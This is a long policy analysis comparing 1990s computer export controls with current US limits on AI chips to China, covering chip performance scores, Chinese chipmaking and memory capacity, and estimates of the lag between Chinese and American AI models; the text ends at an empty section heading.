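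In the 1990s the American formula measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It treated every part of the computer as constantly busy, so real programs ran more slowly than the formula implied. Early in the decade exporters could ship machines of up to 12.5 MTOPS under a general licence, a standing permission that required no application. A separate, higher threshold defined supercomputers, and it rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

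Under strict safeguards, operators of machines of 195 MTOPS or more also had to keep them off networks and control who held passwords and which programs ran. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), a group of American and Russian specialists, explained in *High-Performance Computing* why nobody could control smaller machines this way. Cray had just over 300 of its main supercomputers installed, few enough to track. But the industry sold about 500,000 workstations (powerful desktop computers) a year, and owners resold them after a few years. A smuggler could fit hundreds of the machines' microprocessors in a suitcase.

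### The Stanford test

The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a Stanford University team led by Seymour Goodman to study where a threshold could work. The team set out its framework in *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995) and applied it again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer 1998). The team argued that controls make sense only if some problem of great importance to national security requires high-performance computing, a country of concern has the scientific and military means to pursue that problem, and the computers have features that make them controllable.

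These premises put a threshold between two bounds. To be enforceable, it has to be at least as high as the fastest machine that governments cannot control at a tolerable cost. It also has to be low enough that important military work still requires machines above it, or the rule protects nothing. The lower bound rises every year with the computer market, while the computing that a given weapons calculation needs stays roughly the same, so the lower bound may eventually reach the upper one.

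The General Accounting Office's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) summarises the 1995 findings of Goodman's team. The team judged that American machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and that those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and others at 10,000 or more. The team concluded that controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much and damage the credibility of the whole control system.

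The Clinton administration used these findings in January 1996, when it sorted countries into four tiers by how much they concerned U.S. officials. The table shows the MTOPS limits it set then and the ones it announced in August 2000.

| Tier | Examples | January 1996 | August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa and Asia | 10,000 | 45,000 |
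| 3 | Russia, China, India, Israel | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Almost total ban | Almost total ban |

The tier depended only on the country. Within tier 3, the threshold also depended on the end user, and a buyer working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons counted as military. The seller had to decide whether a buyer counted as military, often without information that only the government had. Licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

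Some sellers judged badly or did not try very hard. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, after computers reached the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory Arzamas-16 without licences. Ivan Sofronov, one of Goodman's Russian co-authors on the 1994 paper, headed computational mathematics at the laboratory. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, and the computer later went back to the United States.

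### The auditors' objections

The GAO accepted that technology was making control harder, but it thought the Stanford team had not shown where control became impossible. The team's argument depended on smaller machines being too costly to control, but it had not estimated that cost. The team gave a very wide range, from 200 to several thousand, for the number of sales after which machines might become hard to track. It had also not assessed what countries such as China could do with the computers, because the government did not systematically collect the information.

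Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study they relied on called anything below 4,000 uncontrollable. The Energy Department's study of nuclear uses came two and a half years after the decision. It found that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear testing, while a new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on personal computers.

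The auditors also found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions, because American firms dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. This finding is compatible with the Stanford team's concern, which was mostly that American machines would leak through resellers and second-hand sales. Market developments soon supported the team's general forecast, despite its weak evidence. By 2004 most new desktop computers performed between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and under the 1996 limit, exporting many of them to a civilian buyer in Russia would have required a licence.

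By 2000 the administration was basing the threshold on what manufacturers were about to sell. Eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS were expected to be widely available in early 2001, so officials chose 28,000. Congress had required the president to report on every important military use that a new threshold would permit. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) counted 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, while the president's report discussed 22. Five months after his report, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, but the law still required them. The tier 3 limit rose to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, and the Bush administration announced a rise to 190,000 a year later.

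### Clusters and the arrangement with Japan

The second kind of failure worried the GAO more. Researchers could connect ordinary computers into a cluster and have them work on parts of a problem at the same time. By 1999, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that officials chose the following year. The fastest mass-market microprocessor expected that autumn was rated at 6,100 MTOPS, so on paper a dozen could reach 70,000. An Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design.

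Specialists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand without a vendor's software. A cluster also wasted time when its machines had to wait for one another's results, so it worked well as a substitute for a supercomputer only on some problems. No limit on individual machines could address clusters.

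A US arrangement with Japan on supercomputers had the same weakness. The two countries were the main makers of supercomputers, and in 1984 they agreed to coordinate sales to third countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover. They revised the terms in 1986, 1990 and 1994. When Washington raised its threshold for the arrangement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500, an unusual case of an ally wanting the stricter rule. Coordination was feasible because there were only two main suppliers, but the arrangement could not stop anyone from building a cluster out of personal computers.

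One proposal was to control the fast network equipment that joined the machines, but McLoughlin and Fergusson reported the objection that most of it was cheap and available from other countries. Washington instead changed its formula for computer performance in 2006, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. The old measure, MTOPS, gave similar scores to machines built from cheap microprocessors and to specialised vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more to national security. The new formula gave vector processors extra weight.

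### Today's formula

Since 2022 the rules have scored individual AI chips. BIS uses total processing performance, the same measure that sets the limit on rented chips, and gives the exact formula in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as

2 × (peak multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bits in each number).

The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the product of the first two terms usually equals the speed on the datasheet. Chips can usually process shorter numbers proportionately faster, so multiplying by the number of bits keeps the score from changing with the length of the numbers. Where the scores differ, the highest one counts.

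Nvidia rates the H100 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, not counting a shortcut for data full of zeros, which the formula excludes. Its score is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same score. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 148 × 16, or about 2,370. The H100's score is nearly seven times the H20's.

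### Chips designed to fit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed an export licence only if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was aimed at clusters, which depend on fast links between chips. Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by keeping a chip below either threshold. It sold China the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes as basically identical to the A100 and H100 but with slower connections.

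| Chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 limits | Licence under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

A slower link matters less if programmers reduce the data that chips exchange. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and rewrote its software to work around the slow link.

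A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link condition, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. To stop buyers from combining smaller chips instead, it added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring 1,600 or more now needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92, and a second set of limits covers some weaker or less dense chips.

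A density limit keeps designers from avoiding the licence requirement simply by making smaller chips. If an H100 were cut into quarters, each quarter would score a little under 4,000, below a limit of 4,800, but it would still need a licence because its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 19. To avoid the requirement, a designer has to put less computing on each square millimetre of silicon, which raises the cost of each operation. The H20 has the same area as an H100, 814 square millimetres, but only 15% of its score. Its density is 2.9, just below a limit of 3.2, and its score is just below a limit of 2,400.

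BIS thus made clustering more expensive without preventing it. A data-centre chip scoring under 1,600 needs no licence under these limits whatever its density, and ten chips just below that score would together match an H100's rated performance. Chips for other markets, such as gaming graphics cards, are exempt from the limits if they score under 4,800. BIS included this exemption to keep the rule from covering more consumer products as they improved. Even so, Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, and Nvidia made a slower version for China.

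Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards. If each scored 2,000, these weaker chips would together have the raw computing power of about 380,000 H200s. Workstation cards are poorly suited to training very large models because their memory and connections are slower, but separate cards can each answer different users' questions.

The score also leaves out memory speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100's about 3,350. The H20 could therefore be faster than the H100 at some inference, even though its score is 15% of the H100's.

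In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a memory limit when it opened some chips to case-by-case review. To qualify under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip must have a performance score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example, scores about 20,900. As in 2000, officials seem to have set the score limit just above a product they meant to allow.

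### How well the 1990s comparison fits

Unlike the MTOPS limits, several recent rules count total computing power. The 2022 rules restricted chips bound for a supercomputer, which they defined as 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) of high-precision computing within 41,600 cubic feet, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG. The January 2026 cap on exports to China and the November threshold for rented chips are also totals. These limits address the problem the auditors described in 2000, but a total depends on what the buyer does later, so a seller can't compute it from a datasheet alone, as it can a single chip's score.

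By the Stanford team's tests of controllability, AI chips are hard to control in some ways and easier in others. Nvidia sells millions of them through server makers and resellers, and the team thought a few thousand machines were already hard to track. But an eight-chip server is heavy and expensive and needs an industrial power supply. In the 1990s mass-market processors were catching up with supercomputers and replacing them, but the best data-centre chips have moved away from consumer products, partly because they use high-bandwidth memory.

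Clustering is also less of an evasion than it was, because every leading AI developer now links thousands of chips. A limit on each chip mostly determines how many a Chinese company has to buy and power, which raises a rich company's costs more than it stops the company from training models. Matching the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 would take about 107,000 H20s. Those would draw nearly four times as much electricity, and exchanging data among so many chips would slow the work further. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, offered 5.2 times as much computing per dollar as the H20 and 2.6 times as much as the H200.

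A fixed chip limit becomes looser relative to past needs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on Nvidia V100 chips, which score 2,000, less than the H20. The training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H20s running at a third of their peak speed could complete in about ten weeks. Developers now need far less computation to reach the same ability. If a weapons designer needs only what a model could do in 2020, the chip limits no longer prevent them from getting it.

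A fixed performance limit becomes tighter relative to the best chips on sale as those chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a limit frozen for four years would fall to about a seventh of its original level relative to the best chip. The two-year freeze in the House committee's version of the AI Overwatch Act would let the gap between the limit and the best chip grow 2.6-fold. The B300 already scores 23.6 times as high as the H20. Allowing exports of the H200 cut that gap to 3.5 times, almost exactly what it would have been under the 2022 limits.

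An unchanged limit therefore suits a government that wants to preserve a lead better than one that wants to deny a particular weapon. In the 1990s Washington mostly wanted to deny weapons, and it had to relax its limits as consumer products became more powerful. Today it has both aims. But the widening gap reflects only what American companies may sell. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which scores several times as high as the H20. Once Chinese factories can make enough of such chips, a limit at the H20's level will keep Nvidia out of the market without denying Chinese developers anything they cannot buy at home.

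## Making the chips at home

Chinese factories are still far from making enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's. To make its own chips, a country needs designs, machines and the skill to use them, and it may get some of these from abroad despite the controls. The Soviet Union obtained many Western designs and machines, but its computers never caught up with the West's.

### Ryad and the chip lines

In the 1960s Soviet engineers designed good computers of their own, such as the BESM-6, but the different models could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, a family of mainframes of different sizes that ran the same software. In 1969 the Soviet Union and its East European allies agreed to copy the family under the name Ryad, which let them use IBM's large stock of programs instead of writing their own. The first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s,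 about seven years after IBM delivered its first 360s, and by then IBM was selling the 360's successor, the 370.

The Soviets copied the 370 as well. Their purchasing list in the mid-1970s included documents on three 370 models, operating system data no older than 1974 and information on IBM's next projects. Soviet engineers also copied Western disk drives for military versions of Ryad.

Soviet engineers could copy much of a computer's design from documents, but they needed special machines to make its chips. By the mid-1980s, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment through the trading networks that also supplied their computers. In one year of the early 1970s, they illegally bought 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces and 10 machines for aligning circuit patterns on silicon.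 Some operations may each have delivered a whole production line.

The Office credited this equipment with cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. For that to be true, Soviet industry must have covered roughly 16 years of Western progress in about a decade. The Office, which wanted tighter controls, did not publish how it measured the lead. Its figures also conflict with the 1978 estimate by the Pentagon's Maurice Mountain, who thought that controls had contributed to a lead of 2–5 years. The lead is unlikely to have shrunk that much in three years, so the two estimates probably measured different things, such as laboratory samples and mass production.

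Neither estimate shows how many years the controls added. If the Office was right about the equipment, a watertight embargo might have preserved up to six more years of lead by 1985.

### Why copying was not enough

Engineers cannot copy a chip until they have one. They then have to work out how it functions, find substitutes for parts and materials, and set up production. If this takes five years every time, a country that only copies will stay five years behind. If the number of transistors on a chip also doubles every two years, the copier's chips will have about a sixth as many as the newest ones.

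The Office expected the lag to grow because Soviet engineers copying the newest circuits would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together and master more complicated production steps. The Office thought the Soviets were weak in design, testing and integration rather than in basic science. Soviet laboratories could understand an advanced device, but factories struggled to produce it reliably in large numbers.

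*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to this difficulty in absorbing technology. The Office blamed poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West. These problems matter especially in chipmaking, where a plant improves by finding out why chips fail and changing the process. A Soviet manager who had to meet a production target had little reason to stop the line for experiments, and his customers could not switch suppliers.

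If this is right, the embargo explains less of the Soviet lag. But the two explanations are compatible. A factory that already struggled to use foreign machines would have struggled more when it had to get them through smugglers, without the maker's training, spare parts or repairs.

### What espionage was worth to East Germany

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson measured how much stolen knowledge helped communist East Germany's economy. They used records from the country's foreign intelligence service, which logged the information its informants sent between 1970 and 1989. They matched this information to industries and tested whether the productivity gap with the same industry in West Germany narrowed more where East German industries received more information.

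"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that the average productivity gap between East and West Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without East German espionage. A few high-quality reports accounted for most of the benefit, and industries already close to West Germany's level gained the most.

Spies probably concentrated on industries that the government was also supporting in other ways, which could make espionage look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson's result held up when they checked it against other channels of technology transfer. But they measured productivity rather than military strength, so we can't tell from their study how much stolen technology helped the Warsaw Pact's armies.

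Their finding about industries near the frontier supports the absorption argument and suggests that foreign technology is more useful to China than it was to the Soviet bloc. Chinese companies compete for customers, hire engineers with foreign experience and already make many kinds of chip well. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, earns 10% of the world's revenue from ordinary memory chips.

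### Advanced chips without the best machines

China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes processors for Huawei's Ascend line of AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The finest pattern of lines it can print in one exposure has a spacing, from the middle of a line to the middle of the gap beside it, of roughly

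*k* × *λ* / *NA*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how widely the lens gathers it, and *k* cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an *NA* of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. An ordinary EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an *NA* of 0.33, and its limit is about 10.

SMIC prints features smaller than the DUV limit by printing one layer in several steps and placing new lines between the old ones. Each extra step takes time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

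SMIC uses Dutch machines for this. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect. The name "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips rather than a measurement.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. Epoch expects SMIC to stay at about the 5-nanometre generation until at least 2030. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

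SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of its chips that work. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that almost 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier, but many of those chips probably contained silicon from TSMC. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is

*e*^(−*A* × *D*),

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work.

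This probably explains why Huawei made the pieces of silicon, or dies, in its AI chips smaller. The Ascend 910C of 2025 joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, a wafer would yield about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller. Making 1.5 million chips a year with two small dies each would then take about 5,000 wafers a month.

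SMIC has much more capacity than that. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, conservatively estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's advanced capacity would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. It forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production. That looks right even if real yields are well below those in the example, though Huawei must share the capacity. Chips for its phones are made on the same production lines, and its rival Cambricon hoped to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

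### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Much of Huawei's recent chip output came from TSMC rather than SMIC. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside an Ascend chip. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei, and Washington put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

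The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. At two dies a chip, that is enough for over 1.4 million 910Cs, each about four-fifths as fast as an H100. By this estimate, a single false customer, Sophgo, got Huawei the equivalent of several years of smuggling at the 2024 pace. Sophgo only had to order a design that TSMC's staff did not recognise as Huawei's, while smugglers have to get finished servers past customs.

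### The memory bottleneck

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them vertically. One faulty layer can spoil a whole stack, so small differences in skill have large effects. In an eight-layer stack, about 72% of stacks work if each layer succeeds 96% of the time, but only about a quarter work if each layer succeeds 84% of the time.

CXMT's position resembles the second case. Popa, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, reports that 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced high-bandwidth memory meets the specification, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT still expected to start limited production by the end of December because Chinese chipmakers were so short of memory. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies raised their AI chip prices by 20% to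 50% in September as memory costs rose.

Until now Huawei has relied mainly on foreign memory. The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory only in December 2024, two years after it restricted AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the rule took effect. It expects the supply to run out in 2026.

Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage. A model first processes the whole question, which takes a lot of computation, and then generates the answer word by word, which depends more on fast memory. Huawei therefore makes two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR, for processing questions, uses slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. The 950DT, for generating answers, gets the high-bandwidth memory.

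### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table's last column converts these to H100 equivalents by peak speed, counting each 950 as half an H100 and treating the rest of the total as 910Cs.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
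| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would provide less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the top of the range. Foreign memory accounts for more than 40% of Huawei's computing power.

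Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. In 2025 Bloomberg described a Huawei plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* notes that this total included dies already in storage. At two dies a chip, it would be enough for at most 800,000 chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that about 600,000 of them were to be 910Cs. The *Wall Street Journal*, however, reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

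The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate is probably the 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year* that, in late November, no Chinese maker was yet producing this memory in volume and Huawei was shipping its own without naming the supplier. If those chips slip into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output falls to about 760,000 H100 equivalents. According to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei has acknowledged that it cannot keep up with demand.

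Epoch AI's estimate also affects the dispute over selling H200s to China. Khawam judged that the legal maximum of nearly 900,000 H200s would be about twice what Chinese factories could make in 2026. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's AI chip production to Huawei, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the exports would increase China's new supply by about four-fifths, rather than tripling it as Khawam's estimate implies. But half of Huawei's chips have slow memory, so this comparison understates how much the H200s would add.

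These conversions also assume that developers can use all of a chip's rated speed. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

Next year could be worse for Huawei, because it will have to replace the stockpiled memory. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. That estimate excludes chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, but adding as many of those as in 2026 would raise the total only to about 1.4 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

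But if memory factories expand as fast as optimists expect, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make between 12 million and 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would still be far below Nvidia's output that year, though more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

### Building the machines

China's chipmakers will depend on the foreign lithography machines they already own until Chinese companies can make good replacements. Lithography machines are harder to copy than the chips Soviet engineers copied. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that one EUV machine has more than 100,000 components.

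China has started producing immersion DUV machines in an effort led by Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts this July news with the AI Futures Project's forecast, made a month earlier, that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

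The forecast may turn out to be right. Chinese manufacturers expected to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML planned to ship 130 in 2026 and raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. The Chinese machines are also less precise and reliable, and some critical parts are Japanese. But a few dozen would matter to SMIC if it lost access to ASML's machines, so they could weaken the controls without reaching commercial scale.

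China is further from making its own EUV machines. In October the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. The prototype produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while commercial machines need at least about 250. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine with this one would print only a small fraction as many wafers as a commercial machine. The company promised a commercial version in three to five years. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Two South Korean professors suggested that such announcements were partly meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that the restrictions were pointless.

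The Chinese government has a separate EUV prototype that has not yet produced chips. It wants chips from the machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Even a working machine would take years to become productive, since ASML needed more than a decade to get from its first EUV prototypes to mass production.

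Huawei plans to get around the limit by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. American export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and expects to use the technique in Ascend chips in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack much denser circuits two years earlier.

### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

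James Lewis and others argue that the controls have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. The controls could make China more self-reliant and still leave it with fewer chips. Suppose a country makes one chip for every nine it imports. If imports stop and home production triples, the country goes from 10% to 100% self-reliant but loses 70% of its chip supply.

Some of the growth in China's production would also have happened without the export controls. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a state-backed company, has worked on lithography since 2002. After the chip plan of 2014, the government's Made in China 2025 programme aimed to meet 40% of the country's chip needs from domestic production by 2020. The research firm IC Insights put the actual 2020 figure at about 16%.

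Chinese chip companies had state money before the controls, but too few customers. Huawei had TSMC make its best chips, and Chinese factories preferred Dutch, Japanese and American machines because they worked better. The controls forced these buyers to consider Chinese suppliers, who could then learn from their complaints. Huawei has since invested in the toolmaker SiCarrier and begun building its own chip factories. Chinese AI companies that have to use Ascend chips also help Huawei improve its software. Glitz and Meyersson found signs that stolen knowledge displaced East Germany's own research. This offers some support for the argument that the controls could backfire, since losing access to foreign technology may encourage domestic research.

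But their main result was that access to foreign technology raised productivity, and China lost a great deal of it. Without controls, Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC, whose most advanced chips now have about twice the transistor density of SMIC's. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018 and would probably have had several by now. Chinese chip designers could also have bought Korean memory.

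A rough calculation suggests that the controls have so far deprived China of more chips than they have led it to make. China provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. If it could buy even 15% of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would receive about 3.5 million H100 equivalents, three times what all Chinese factories are likely to make. The loss would therefore be larger even if China made all its AI chips because of the controls. The loss and gain would be equal only if China's share of Nvidia's output were about 5%. That share is possible, because Beijing has restricted purchases of H200s to protect Chinese chipmakers and might have done something similar without American controls.

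The argument that the controls will backfire is stronger for the 2030s. If they help China make good memory chips and DUV machines sooner, Washington will lose influence over both, and Chinese companies may sell them abroad. How likely this is depends on which goods the controls cover. Chinese toolmakers already have large sales in etching and deposition, so restrictions there mostly give them more customers. They have no EUV lithography machines to sell yet, so customers for those have to wait.

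Immersion DUV machines are between these extremes. Liu (2026) reports in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that analysts think ASML's dominance is safe unless the United States intervenes. The MATCH Act would intervene by stopping sales and servicing for leading Chinese chipmakers. SMIC would then have to rely on the first few dozen Chinese machines and on Dutch ones that ASML could no longer repair. Its output would probably fall for several years, and Chinese lithography companies would get all of its new orders.

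## How far apart the models are

Huawei will probably supply less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones. This year's estimates of the lag run from under two months to about ten. Much of that spread comes from which dates and tests the estimates use.

### Counting the months

To measure a lag, researchers give models the same tests, turn each model's results into one score, and look up when the leading side first reached the score its rival has now. If a rival releases a model with score *s* on date *r*, then

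lag = *r* − *t*(*s*),

where *t*(*s*) is the first date on which the leading side had a model scoring *s* or more.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used this rule in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. He took the scores from an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and it scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

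By 3 December, the date of Raschka's comparison, the lag was 93 days. Kimi's score had not changed, and nobody had released a better open-weight model. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. Measured on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would have been 52 days.

A lag of this kind grows by a day every day and drops when the rival releases a better model. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its parameters came out in late July. By 3 November it was 194 days behind, and the next day K3.1 Pro cut Moonshot's lag to 64 days. Headlines tend to give the lag on release day, when it is lowest. Over those roughly 100 days, Kimi K3's lag averaged nearly five months.

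Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so measuring the gap in months requires another choice. Epoch AI's general index of model ability gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore between five and eight months behind, or five by the rule above. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), also fits smooth trend lines to each country's best scores. This removes the jumps but can hide a real break in the trend.

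All of these lags measure how long China took to match past American models. A government may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model, and that wait is longer if American progress has sped up. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it appeared in July, but that Chinese developers would need roughly nine to eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The second figure is a forecast that assumes past trends continue.

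### The latest measurements

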